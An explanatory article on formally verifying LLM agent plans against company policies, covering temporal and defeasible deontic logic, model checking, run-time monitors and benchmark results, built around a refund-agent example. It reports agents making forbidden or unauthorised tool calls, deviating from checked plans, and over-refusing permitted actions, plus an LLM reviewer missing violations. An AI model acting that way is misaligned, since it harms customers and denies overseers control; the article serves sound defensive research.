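# Formally checking AI agent plans against organizational policies before they execute

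## AI agents, their plans and the policies they must follow

Companies have begun to give routine office work, such as refunds and rebookings, to AI agents, which are programs that can act on company systems as well as answer questions. These companies have written policies on how that work must be done. Formal checking of agent plans tries to establish by computation, before an agent acts, that the actions in its plan obey those policies. It borrows from business process management, the study of how organizations arrange and run their work. Since the 1990s, researchers in that field have translated laws and company rules into logic and used software to test workflows against them. Whether their methods work for AI agents depends on what an agent's plan is, what a policy requires and when the check takes place.

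### Agents and plans

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, chooses and makes tool calls to carry out a task. A tool call is one request to an outside system, with named arguments. For example, a refund agent might call a payment tool with an order number, an amount and an account. Some tools only read data, but most of the risk comes from tools that change it, because a payment or a cancelled booking can be hard to undo.

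Many agents choose each tool call only after seeing the result of the last one. Others first produce a plan, which describes the tool calls the agent may make, their order and the conditions for each. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines a plan more narrowly, as a finite sequence of actions. That definition suits tasks where the agent has nothing left to find out once it starts. A refund agent, however, starts without knowing whether the goods are faulty or what a manager will decide, so its plan needs branches. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents a plan as a graph, in which each arrow is a step with a condition that must hold before the agent may take it. In one of its examples, an airline agent looks up a reservation, calculates how many hours ago the customer booked, and cancels the reservation if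 the answer is 24 or less. Otherwise, it declines to cancel.

The plan looks sensible but breaks the airline's policy, which also requires the agent to check that the customer has not already flown part of the trip. Dantas and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the way models assemble plans from statistical patterns, which can produce a fluent plan that ignores a rule about order, such as requiring authentication before access to data.

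### Policies, workflows and traces

A policy is an organization's written statement of what its staff and software must, may and must not do. A norm is a single obligation, prohibition or permission drawn from a policy or a law. A formal rule is a norm written in a logic, so that a program can decide whether a given course of action obeys it. Translating norms into formal rules is difficult because people write policies for other people and leave a good deal to common sense.

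A workflow is the fixed arrangement of steps an organization follows to do a recurring piece of work. Analysts usually draw workflows in BPMN (Business Process Model and Notation), a standard diagram language with boxes for tasks, arrows for their order and diamonds where paths split or join. A trace is one complete sequence of steps, either one that a workflow or plan allows or one that somebody has carried out and a log has recorded. A rule such as "approval comes before payment" is true or false of a single trace, so checking a workflow against the rule means checking every trace the workflow allows.

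People were running rules as programs before workflow research began. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated a large part of the 1981 statute into Prolog, a language in which programs consist of if-then rules. In their version of its opening clause, a person is a British citizen if they were born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force and, at the time of birth, had a parent who was a citizen or was settled there. When a condition was vague, they assumed it held and attached it to the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." They also observed that organizations' internal rules have the same character as legislation, and suggested building payroll software directly on sick-pay law and holiday rules. Their program mostly decided one person's case at a time, while later research on workflow compliance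 examined whether every case that passes through a procedure will come out as the rules require.

### A refund agent with five rules

Take a retailer whose refund agent works under five rules.

- **R1.** A manager must approve any refund over €500 before the agent pays it.
- **R2.** The agent may not pay a refund that the customer requests more than 30 days after delivery.
- **R3.** The retailer must refund faulty goods whatever the date.
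- **R4.** The retailer must pay a refund that is due within 14 days of the request. If it pays late, it must also give the customer a €20 credit.
- **R5.** The agent may not pay anything to an account under fraud review.

A customer asks for her money back on a faulty coffee machine that cost €620. She makes the request 45 days after delivery.

R1 applies because €620 is over the limit. R2 forbids the refund because 45 days is more than 30, while R3 requires it because the machine is faulty. A human clerk would readily treat R3 as an exception to R2. A program that applies both rules literally cannot satisfy them, so somebody has to specify which one prevails. If R3 prevails, the retailer has until day 59 after delivery to pay, after which it also owes the credit. If the fraud team opens a review of her account on day 50, R5 blocks the payment, but none of the five rules specifies whether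 the review also pauses the deadline in R4.

The rules also differ in what a checker needs. Checking R1 requires knowing the order of two steps, and checking R2 requires date arithmetic. R5 depends on a fact that can change from one hour to the next. The retailer can break R3 by doing nothing, so software that only blocks bad tool calls will not catch that breach. R4 combines a deadline with a compensation, a second obligation that takes effect when the retailer breaks the first and that repairs the breach.

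Suppose the agent looks up the order, confirms the fault, obtains the manager's approval, checks the account and pays €620 on day 47. With R3 ranked above R2, this trace complies with the policy. If the approval came after the payment, the trace would break R1, even though the customer would receive the same money and the retailer's database might end up looking the same. R1's wording leaves unclear whether an agent that pays €310 twice has broken the rule, because "refund" could mean a single payment, which is below €500, or the whole sum, which is above it.

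### When a check can take place

Dantas and colleagues distinguish checks before, during and after execution. Splitting "before" in two helps with comparison to workflow research, and gives four possible times for a check.

An organization can check a workflow when it designs it, before there is a specific customer or purchase. The checker therefore has to account for every possible amount and date, but its result holds for all later cases that follow the workflow. For example, it can show that payment never comes before approval on the branch for refunds over €500.

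A plan can also be checked after an agent proposes it for one case but before the agent acts. At that point some facts are fixed (€620, day 45, possibly the fault), while others, such as the manager's answer, are still open. If the plan fails the check, the agent can write another, losing only computing time.

A monitor is a component outside the agent that checks each proposed tool call just before it runs and blocks those that break a formal rule. Because it works with current facts, it is the natural place to enforce R5. A check of the plan can establish that the agent will look up the account's status before paying, but not what that status will be. However, the monitor has information only about what has already happened and the proposed call. It can stop a payment that comes too early but cannot make the agent pay later, and by the time it blocks a call, the agent may already have taken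 steps that leave no good way to finish.

Afterwards, auditors can check the logs to see whether the retailer met the 14-day deadline. They can no longer prevent a violation, but the retailer can still pay the €20 credit.

### How far a plan resembles a workflow

An agent's plan, when written as a graph with conditions, is much like a BPMN diagram. Both set out steps, order and branches in a form that software can read before any step is carried out. Each allows a certain set of traces, and one can check whether all of those traces obey the rules. This similarity is the reason to expect that older methods for checking BPMN diagrams could also work on agent plans.

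Agent plans differ from workflows mostly in who writes them and how often. Analysts draw a workflow once, colleagues review it, and the organization may run thousands of cases through it, so a check that takes an afternoon is acceptable. An agent writes a new plan for every task, and the system that He and colleagues built for customer-service conversations writes one at each turn of the dialogue. Nobody reads these plans before they run, and the same model given the same task twice may produce two different ones. The check therefore has to run without human help and finish before the customer gives up waiting. When a plan fails, the check also has to return a reason the agent can use to repair it. Checking is somewhat easier in one respect, because a plan for one case is usually smaller than a workflow for all cases.

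A more serious difference is that the agent may not follow its plan. The software that runs a designed workflow normally offers only the steps in the diagram, though staff can and do work around it. An LLM agent can have a checked plan and still make a different call. A proof about the plan covers the agent's actions only while the agent follows the plan. He and colleagues leave their agent free to choose its tools by default, so they add a monitor that checks every call again at run time.

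### How well unguarded agents follow policy

Researchers usually measure this on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs from Sierra, a company that builds such agents. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes 50 tasks for an airline, 115 for a retailer and 114 for a telecom company. The retail agent has 13 tools and a database of 1,000 orders. In telecom the customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode, and the agent must talk the customer through using them. A second LLM plays the customer from a script that the agent never sees. The agent receives the company's policy as ordinary text in its prompt. In the basic set-up, called "unguarded" here, nothing else enforces the policy.

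The policies are much like R1 to R5. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) classes about two thirds of the airline's requirements as procedural, such as obtaining the customer's explicit consent or reading a record before changing it. It counts 24 of the 50 airline tasks as calling for a refusal and 26 as calling for an action. Scoring depends mainly on the outcome. The final state of the database must be correct and, in some tasks, certain statements about the conversation must be true.

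On that measure, the original domains are close to solved. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, a March 2026 release that corrected many of the tasks, reported a score of about 85% for text agents with reasoning. In May, Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reported that frontier models routinely scored above 80% on the first attempt, and the top telecom score in Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* is 99.1%. Scores are much lower when the policy is long. Sierra's newer banking domain spreads the rules and procedures over 698 documents, and the best model in May, GPT-5.5, passed 37.4% of its tasks on the first attempt and 20.6% on all four attempts. Finding the right documents is only part of the difficulty, since the best result in March was still around 40% when Sierra gave agents those documents.

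Scores in the older domains also fall when agents must pass the same task repeatedly. Kang and colleagues ran each airline task four times and counted only those that an agent passed every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 72%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 48% and GPT 5.4 46%. By this measure, GPT 5.4 passed 75% of the refusal tasks but only 19% of the action tasks, so it failed more often at carrying out permitted requests than at refusing forbidden ones. Some of the failures were caused by the test rather than the agents. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the benchmark's first version, and Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made an error serious enough to make the task fail in 13% of airline conversations.

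None of these scores is a compliance rate, because an agent can reach the right final state while breaking a rule. He et al. measured completion and compliance separately. Without a guard, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 64% of airline tasks but only 52% without breaking a formal rule. In retail, the figures were 53.5% and 46.5%. They ran the models at low reasoning effort, which probably explains why completion was so far below Sierra's numbers. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 broke at least one rule in 42% of airline tasks. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) covers 2,160 airline and retail conversations, and agents made a forbidden change to the database in 11.1% of those without added checks. Another LLM, asked to review the transcripts, passed at least ten of 11 conversations that contained a forbidden change.

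The breaches are mostly mundane. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) put a monitor in front of five small Qwen models and sorted the 1,702 calls it stopped by type of violation, with some calls counted under more than one type. In 572 the agent lacked authority, most often because the customer had not confirmed the change, and 411 were made before a required earlier step, the mistake R1 is meant to prevent. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tested a rule almost identical to R1 on 13 small open-weight models, without stating it in the task prompt. Each model worked through a queue of ten refunds in which the seventh was over the approval limit and had no manager's approval. Correctly handling a similar-looking refund earlier in the queue could lead a model to pay the seventh, which it should have withheld.

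## Writing obligations, prohibitions and permissions in temporal logic

Before a program can check the refund agent's plan, somebody has to write each of the five rules so precisely that every possible trace either obeys it or breaks it. The agent breaks R1 the instant it pays without approval, whereas the retailer breaks R4 only when a deadline passes without payment. Temporal logic, a logic for statements about order in time, handles both kinds of rule well. Researchers have argued since 2014 about whether it can also handle permissions, and the answer affects how to write rules for an agent.

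### How each kind of norm breaks

*ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (Governatori, 2014) classifies norms by when they apply and what violates them. It gives every step of a trace two lists, one of the facts that hold after the step and one of the obligations in force at that step. An obligation is in force from step *n* to step *m*, and its kind determines which traces violate it.

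| Kind of norm | A trace breaks it if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual obligation | the required thing is false at the one step where the obligation is in force | acknowledge a telephone complaint during the call |
| Achievement obligation | the required thing is true at no step from *n* to *m* | acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days |
| Preemptive achievement obligation | the required thing is true at no step up to *m*, counting steps before *n* | report a cash shipment at any time before it moves |
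| Perdurant obligation | the deadline passes with the required thing still undone; the obligation then stays in force | acknowledge the complaint even when the two days are over |
| Maintenance obligation | the required thing is false at any step from *n* to *m* | keep an alcohol licence on display |
| Prohibition | the forbidden thing is true at any step from *n* to *m* | take no debt-collection action over a bill while the customer's complaint is open |
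| Permission | no trace can break it | a restaurant with a licence may sell alcohol |

Governatori calls an obligation "preemptive" if an agent may meet it early, and "perdurant" if it remains in force after being violated. He treats a prohibition as a maintenance obligation to do the opposite. A permission affects a check only indirectly, by switching off a prohibition or activating another norm.

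In the refund policy, R1, R2 and R5 are prohibitions, and R5 lasts as long as the fraud review does. R3 is an achievement obligation, and R4 sets its deadline. R3 is also perdurant, because a retailer that misses day 14 owes the credit and still owes the refund. Policies rarely make clear whether an obligation is preemptive. Suppose the retailer also required an identity check whenever a customer asks for a refund, and the agent had already verified her identity at the start of the conversation. The earlier check would satisfy the obligation only if the obligation is preemptive, so whoever writes the formal rule has to decide whether it is.

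In the complaint-handling section of an Australian telecommunications code, Governatori counted 90 distinct achievement obligations, 41 of them preemptive, along with 11 maintenance obligations, seven prohibitions and five punctual obligations. Complaint handling probably involves more duties to act than most tasks a company would give an agent. Even so, the usual way to breach a text like this is by failing to do something it requires, and as with R3, no monitor can block that.

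### Linear temporal logic and Declare

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a trace by means of atoms, simple statements such as *pay* or *approve* that are true or false at each step. It joins them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), and it adds operators for time:

- X *a* ("next"): *a* is true at the next step.
- F *a* ("eventually"): *a* is true now or at some later step.
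- G *a* ("always"): *a* is true now and at every later step.
- *a* U *b* ("until"): *b* is true now or at some later step, and *a* is true at every step before that.

A common addition is weak until, *a* W *b*, which also holds if *b* never comes true, as long as *a* stays true to the end.

The original logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, assumes traces that never end. Plans and business processes end, and *T-ILR* (2025) credits De Giacomo and Vardi with the 2013 version for finite traces. This version uses the same symbols, but some formulas change meaning. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) gives the example of G F *a*, which on an infinite trace means that *a* keeps recurring forever. On a finite trace, it is true exactly when *a* holds at the last step. Anyone who copies a formula from a hardware verification textbook into an agent checker should therefore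 confirm what it means on a finite trace.

Most of the kinds of norm now have a direct translation. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) describes an obligation by a requirement, a trigger that brings it into force and a deadline. A trace satisfies an achievement obligation if, whenever the trigger is true, the requirement becomes true at that step or later and no deadline comes first. In LTL this is

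G(*trigger* → (¬*deadline* U *requirement*)).

For a maintenance obligation, the part after the arrow becomes *requirement* W *deadline*, and for a prohibition it becomes ¬*forbidden* W *deadline*. A punctual obligation needs only G(*trigger* → *requirement*). The formula for a preemptive obligation must also refer to earlier steps, which is possible in versions of the logic with past operators, such as the one in *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (2025). A permission has no formula of its own because no trace can violate it.

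The achievement formula is false on a trace that ends while a refund is outstanding, even if the deadline is still days away. This result is useful when checking a plan, because nothing in the plan would lead to the payment.

Few compliance officers want to write formulas. Researchers in process mining, who study event logs, have therefore collected the most useful ones into a language of ready-made patterns, Declare. As *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) explains, Declare is "open": whoever carries out the process may do anything in any order so long as the resulting trace satisfies the patterns. This suits an LLM agent better than a fixed diagram would. *Time to Reason* (2026) lists formulas for the patterns, including these:

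| Pattern | Formula | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Response | G(*a* → F *b*) | after every refund request there is a decision |
| Precedence | (¬*b* U *a*) ∨ G ¬*b* | no payment until approval |
| Responded existence | F *a* → F *b* | if the agent pays, it also writes a case note, before or after |
| Not co-existence | F *a* → ¬F *b* | the agent never both refunds and replaces the goods |

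R1 is an instance of precedence. If *pay* stands for a payment over €500, the rule is

(¬*pay* U *approve*) ∨ G ¬*pay*.

The trace *look up order, confirm fault, approve, check account, pay* passes because approval comes at the third step and there is no payment at the first two, which makes the left half true. In *look up order, confirm fault, pay, approve*, payment comes before approval, so the left half is false. The right half is also false because the agent did pay, so the trace fails. A trace in which the agent looks up the order and then does nothing also passes. It obeys R1 but breaks R3, so an agent checked only against formulas like this one could comply by refusing everyone.

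Declare cannot express some rules that arise in ordinary office work. *Evaluation of Compliance Rule Languages for Modelling Regulatory Compliance Requirements* tested seven rule languages on nine requirements from a process in the finance industry. Declare could not express two of them, but other languages in the comparison did so by referring to the person or role doing the task. R1 also depends on who does the task, since the approval has to come from a manager, and the atom *approve* does not record who gave it.

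### Model checking, step by step

Model checking searches all of a system's possible behaviour for a trace that breaks a temporal formula. López and Hildebrandt (2024), in *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance*, reviewed 46 studies and found that model checking is the de facto standard technique in the field. Suppose the refund agent proposes this plan for the €620 machine: look up the order; if the customer reports a fault, confirm it and pay; otherwise ask a manager, and pay only if she approves.

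1. The checker turns the plan into a graph. Each node is a position in the plan, and each arrow is a tool call or an event such as the manager's answer. This plan has seven positions, counting the start and the two possible endings.
2. It turns R1 into an automaton, a small machine that reads a trace one step at a time and remembers only what matters for the rule. R1 needs three states. The machine starts in "waiting", moves to "cleared" on an approval and to "broken" on a payment, and never leaves "cleared" or "broken".
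3. It runs the two together. Each combined state is a pair, such as "order looked up, waiting". There are at most 21 pairs here.
4. Starting from the first pair, it follows every arrow and marks each pair it reaches. A plan with a loop can have infinitely many traces, but the number of pairs is finite, so the search always stops.
5. If it reaches a pair containing "broken", the path that led there is a counterexample. If it does not, every trace of the plan obeys R1.

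In this plan, the search finds the path *look up order, confirm fault, pay*. The agent treated the fault as a reason to skip the manager's approval. Given this path, the agent can add the missing approval to the first branch and resubmit the plan.

Rules that require something to happen need one more test. No single call can violate the response pattern, so the checker searches for a path through the plan that ends with the automaton in a state where a response is still due.

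Users do not need to see any of this formalism. Awad's doctoral thesis lets analysts draw their rules as visual patterns and maps each drawing to a temporal formula. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* uses the same kind of automaton during execution to follow a single running case and report the status of each rule.

### What plain LTL lacks for tool calls

Most of what a refund policy regulates is in a tool call's arguments, but an atomic proposition has no internal parts to represent them. In 2014, Governatori complained that MoBuCom and Compass, two compliance tools built on LTL, mostly checked only the order of tasks. For agents, this leaves four gaps.

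Matching comes first, because without it even R1 goes wrong. Suppose a manager approves the refund on order 17 and the agent then pays €900 on order 18. The trace contains an approval followed by a payment, so it satisfies the formula. *First-order* LTL repairs this with variables and the phrase "for every":

for every order *o*: (¬*pay*(*o*) U *approve*(*o*)) ∨ G ¬*pay*(*o*).

SOTERIA, the plan checker from the previous section, uses first-order formulas over traces. If a plan concerns a short list of orders that the checker already has, a copy of the plain formula for each order works just as well. Copying fails when the agent will only discover the orders while carrying out the plan.

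Amounts are easy to check when they are fixed in advance. A program can compare €620 with €500 before the check starts and set the atom *over_limit* to true. If the amount will come from a tool that the agent has yet to call, the checker has to account for all possible values. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether constraints over numbers and other data can all be true together, can do this. If R1 covers the whole sum when the agent pays €310 twice, the rule has to add up payments across a trace, and first-order LTL needs an extra aggregation operator to do so.

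LTL cannot express a deadline in days because it counts steps, and fourteen days may contain three tool calls or three hundred. *Metric* temporal logic attaches time bounds to the operators, so the deadline in R4 becomes G(*request*(*o*) → F≤14 days *pay*(*o*)) for every order on which a refund is due. *Timed propositional* temporal logic instead uses variables that store the time of an event for later comparison. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) uses those variables because an agent can break the same norm several times, and each deadline must then be matched to the right breach. A retailer with two late refunds, for example, would owe two credits, each tied to its own refund. In either logic, a proof that the plan meets R4 has to assume a maximum number of days for the manager, because nobody can tell beforehand how long the manager will take.

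The origin of a value is the hardest thing to see in a trace. Suppose the retailer requires refunds to go to the account on the original order, and a customer's email asks the agent to use another. A formula can compare the account in the payment call with the account in the order record, but many rules about origin have no such record. A rule that no text from an email may determine the recipient of a payment depends on how the agent arrived at the value, and the same account number can come from different sources. Information-flow tracking, or taint tracking, labels each value with its source and carries the label over to anything the program computes from that value. A temporal formula can refer to these labels but can't create them. If values pass through the language model itself, the cautious approach is to label its output with every source in its input.

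### Governatori's privacy-law argument

These gaps concern data, and adding data to the logic fills them. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, makes a more basic complaint, which is that LTL gets norms themselves wrong. His example is a fictional privacy act that he modelled on Australian law:

- Section 1 forbids collecting personal information without a court order.
- Section 2 makes it a defence to destroy illegally collected personal information before accessing it.
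- Section 3 forbids collecting medical information, unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

A company with no court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses collecting the personal information, but the company never had permission to collect it, so the exception in section 3 does not apply and collecting the medical information is illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen lawyers, including high-court judges, and all of them agreed.

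In the argument below, *A* stands for collecting personal information, *B* for destroying it, *C* for having a court order and *D* for collecting medical information.

1. People can break a norm without making the situation contradictory, and the law still has to give a verdict on what they did.
2. A prohibition is a maintenance obligation, so "*A* is forbidden" becomes G ¬*A*.
3. A permission is the absence of a prohibition. "*A* is permitted" therefore becomes ¬G ¬*A*, which in LTL is the same as F *A*: *A* will happen.
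4. A breach that the offender repairs still counts as legal, if less than ideal. Governatori adds an operator ⊗ for this. ¬*A* ⊗ *B* is true if *A* never happens, or if *A* happens and *B* happens then or later.
5. A trace complies if all the formulas that translate the act are true of it.

The first two steps already clash. If "forbidden" means "never happens", the statement that somebody did a forbidden thing is a contradiction, and a rule that begins "if somebody does a forbidden thing" never applies. The ⊗ operator is there to get round this. With it, the act becomes four formulas:

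- N1: ¬*C* → (¬*A* ⊗ *B*)
- N2: *C* → F *A*
- N3: G ¬*A* → G ¬*D*
- N4: F *A* → F *D*

In the company's trace, *A* and *D* are true at one step, *B* is true at the next, and *C* is never true. N1 holds because the destruction follows the collection. N2 holds because there is no court order. N3 was meant to express that if *A* is forbidden then so is *D*, but it holds because the company did collect personal information, which makes its "if" part false. N4 holds because both collections happened. All four formulas are true, so by step 5 the company complied with the act. Under these formulas, the forbidden action counts as permitted because the company did it.

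In *No Time for Compliance*, Governatori and Hashmi (2015) used a similar example to criticize compliance checkers for business processes, and others took up the point. For instance, *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) cites their paper for the view that LTL is ideal for straightforward safety constraints but less suited to legal or ethical norms.

### What the argument defeats

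Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in step 3. That *A* is permitted and that *A* will happen are different claims. N2 shows this without any paradox, since it condemns a company that obtains a court order and then decides not to collect anything. They leave permissions out of the formulas and describe the traces directly:

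- Fully compliant: G(*C* ∨ (¬*A* ∧ ¬*D*))
- Compliant after a repair: F(¬*C* ∧ *A*) ∧ G((¬*C* ∧ *A*) → F *B*) ∧ G(¬*C* → ¬*D*)
- In violation: F(¬*C* ∧ (*D* ∨ (*A* ∧ ¬F *B*)))

(The first formula is slightly shorter than the original but equivalent to it.) Every possible trace satisfies exactly one of the three. The company's trace has a step with *D* and without *C*, so it satisfies the third, as the lawyers said it should.

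The reply works for the example as stated, but if the company illegally collects ten files and later destroys only one, *B* becomes true and all ten collections count as excused. This is the matching problem again. It is unrelated to permissions, and first-order variables solve it.

Governatori had already partly conceded the point. He wrote that his example defeats one particular formalization and leaves open whether LTL could represent the scenario in some other way. He objected to other ways because a person would first have to work out which traces are legal, and a check against formulas derived from that answer would be uninformative. Five years after the reply, Amantea, Robaldo and colleagues, including Governatori, repeated the objection in *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021), writing that such formulas need an "external oracle" to identify the compliant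 executions.

This seems too strong. Alechina and colleagues read three sections of an act and wrote conditions that also classify traces nobody has thought of yet, rather than listing legal traces and fitting formulas to them. Checking a 40-step workflow against those conditions can certainly reveal something new. But they did some legal reasoning by hand. Section 3 refers to a permission, which they replaced with *C*, the only fact that gives rise to it. If parliament later allowed collection with the person's consent as well, someone would have to find and change every formula containing *C*.

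Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that each side is right about a different question. They first prove that no LTL formula can behave like an obligation. Suppose some formula meant "*p* is obligatory" and was true of exactly the traces that comply with that obligation. Its negation would mean "*p* is not obligatory", which is a permission, and every trace complies with a permission. A trace that complied with the obligation would then satisfy both the formula and its negation, which is impossible. The translation would therefore have failed even if Governatori had chosen a different operator from F.

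Their proof does not apply to formulas that only describe compliant traces. For a simple obligation to do *p* whenever *q* holds, G(*q* → *p*) is enough. They even build the oracle for a whole set of norms. Their program goes through every combination of atoms, uses a prover for defeasible deontic logic (a rule language with exceptions and its own symbols for obligation and permission) to check whether a state with those facts violates a norm, and writes an LTL formula that excludes the violating states. With 20 atoms, this takes over a million calls to the prover. The basic method also gives wrong results for norms about actions, for which they add a second algorithm, and it has trouble with obligations that arise from a breach, such as the €20 credit in R4.

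The argument therefore rules out a way of translating norms, but not the use of LTL to sort traces, which is all a checker of agent plans needs from it. Governatori's case still raises a practical worry about who works out the effect of each permission, and how reliably. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* likewise warns of human error in turning a system of norms into LTL constraints.

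An agent checker can run into the paradox with ordinary rules. Suppose the retailer adds that the agent may send a free spare part to any customer to whom it may pay a refund. Translating this as "no spare part unless there is a refund" would let an agent that wrongly pays a late refund on undamaged goods send the part as well. The correct formula refers to the facts that make a refund permissible. Leaving R1 and R5 aside, it is G(*send_part* → (*within_30_days* ∨ *faulty*)). A cruder mistake is to translate "may" as F. A quick test for this is to check a trace in which the agent never takes the optional action, which should pass but fails under F.

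Checkers could also avoid the hand translation. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) defines a temporal logic with separate symbols for obligation and prohibition, in which an explicit permission to park differs from a lack of evidence that parking is forbidden. Reasoning in the full logic can take exponential memory, but a smaller fragment translates into ordinary LTL with only polynomial growth in size. This fragment covers classical planning problems in which norms can restrict actions and set goals, which is close to what an agent's plan requires. A policy author could then write "may" as a permission, and the translator would produce the temporal formulas.

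## Exceptions and conflicts between rules

R2 and R3 are each easy to write in temporal logic, but every possible trace for the faulty coffee machine breaks one of them. Defeasible deontic logic lets a program treat R3 as an exception to R2, as a clerk would. Deontic logic deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions. A defeasible rule's conclusion holds unless a stronger applicable rule overrides it.

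### How the logic reaches a conclusion

*Applications of Linear Defeasible Logic* (Olivieri, Governatori and colleagues, 2019) uses a vending machine to show how exceptions can be written as separate rules. Under one rule, inserting a dollar produces a can of cola. Under a second, no can comes out if the machine is out of order, and under a third, no can comes out if it is switched off. The first rule does not have to mention either exception.

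Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, add obligations and permissions. Their logic has four ingredients:

- Facts are statements known to be true in the case at hand, such as *late* (the customer asked more than 30 days after delivery) or *faulty*.
- Defeasible rules lead from premises to a conclusion. The rule *faulty* ⇒O *pay* means that if the goods are faulty, paying is normally obligatory. A rule with ⇒P makes its conclusion permitted instead.
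- Defeaters can block a conclusion but never establish one. For example, a defeater for premium customers with special orders can stop the program from concluding that they must pay within seven days, without leading to any other conclusion.
- Priorities state which of two clashing rules wins. R3 > R2 means that R3 does.

A prohibition on paying is an obligation not to pay, written with ¬*pay*. The program concludes that something is obligatory if it meets two conditions:

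1. At least one obligation rule for it is applicable, which means that the program has established all of the rule's premises.
2. Every rule for the opposite is either inapplicable or weaker than some applicable rule for the conclusion.

In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) compare this procedure to an argument in which someone gives a reason, looks for every possible counterargument and has to answer each one. The answers may come from different rules, which Olivieri and colleagues call team defeat. If the counterargument is a permission or a defeater, however, the answer must come from an obligation rule.

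### The coffee machine, then the fraud review

Three of the retailer's rules matter here:

- R2: *late* ⇒O ¬*pay*
- R3: *faulty* ⇒O *pay*
- R5: *under_review* ⇒O ¬*pay*

Suppose the manager has already approved the refund, so R1 does not block it. R3 supports an obligation to pay, while R2 supports a prohibition. Without a priority between them, each rule blocks the other's conclusion, and the program derives neither. Once the policy's author adds R3 > R2, the program concludes that the retailer must pay.

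On day 50 the fraud team opens a review of the customer's account, which makes R5 applicable. R3 still overrides R2, but neither R3 nor R5 has priority over the other, so R5 blocks the obligation to pay and R3 blocks the prohibition.

| Facts | Priorities | Does the program derive an obligation to pay? | Does it derive a prohibition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| late, faulty | none | no | no |
| late, faulty | R3 > R2 | yes | no |
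| late, faulty, under review | R3 > R2 | no | no |
| late, faulty, under review | R3 > R2, R5 > R3 | no | yes |
| late, faulty, under review | R3 > R2, R3 > R5 | yes | no |

R1 can conflict with R3 in a similar way, because R1 forbids a payment until the manager approves it, even if R3 requires that payment. The agent can wait if the manager hasn't answered yet, but if she refuses, the policy doesn't specify whether the customer still gets the money.

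### When neither rule wins

An unresolved clash is dangerous because software often treats "no prohibition found" as permission. A monitor that blocks only forbidden calls would find no prohibition in the table's third row and let the agent pay €620 into an account that the fraud team has just flagged. R5 alone would have stopped the payment, but R3, a rule about faulty goods, removes that protection. Governatori and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which one rule bans vehicles from a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency. With no priority between the rules, both entering and staying out count as permitted.

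Plain temporal formulas are safer in this respect. R5's formula is false on any trace with a payment during the review, and R3's is false on any trace without a payment before the deadline. If the review outlasts the deadline, the checker rejects every plan, which leaves the agent stuck but means somebody will notice. A checker that uses defeasible rules needs a separate test for clashes to give the same warning, and its designers have to decide how to handle the clashes it finds.

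The simplest choice is to block the payment. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticRei, a policy engine for LLM agents that refuses any action that isn't explicitly permitted, and also refuses if the engine fails or times out. Blocking protects the money under review. But R3 is an obligation, and a retailer that blocks the payment and does nothing else may break it.

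Another choice is to let prohibitions always win, as the access-control language Cedar does. This gives a defensible answer for the fraud review but a wrong one for the ordinary coffee-machine case, where the prohibition R2 would beat R3. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) proposes a more flexible order for company AI systems. Its engine compares explicit priority numbers first. If these are equal, "deny" beats "approve" and "approve" beats "allow". If the policies are still tied, the more specific one wins, and the policy's version settles any remaining tie. The retailer could give R3 a higher number than R2. Without a higher number, a narrow exception that allows something would always lose to a broad ban.

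A third option is for the agent to stop and ask a person. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, built the stopping part into a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. One rule forbids the centre cell, and another requires the cube to be there when a sign turns red. If being in the cell and staying out of it both count as permitted, a further rule requires the arm to stop moving. The version of the arm that followed the rules most strictly obeyed this stopping rule at all 1,311 steps where it applied. Stopping does no harm in this simulation, but an office agent that stops while processing a refund could miss the deadline, so it also needs a person to report to.

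*Springdrift* (2026), a system for running LLM agents, responds to clashes between norms by accepting the action, modifying it, or rejecting it and notifying the operator. It applies the first of eight ordered rules that fits. Two or more "coordinate" conflicts, apparently clashes between norms of equal rank, lead it to modify the action. If there is only one, it can reach the last rule, which accepts the action. If "coordinate" does mean equal rank, the payment to the flagged account could therefore go through under *Springdrift* as well.

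Numerical weights avoid deadlock even when full compliance is impossible. In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026), each norm has a weight, and the agent picks the decision with the smallest total weight of violations. However, the retailer must assign a weight to every norm, and enough minor violations can together outweigh a serious one.

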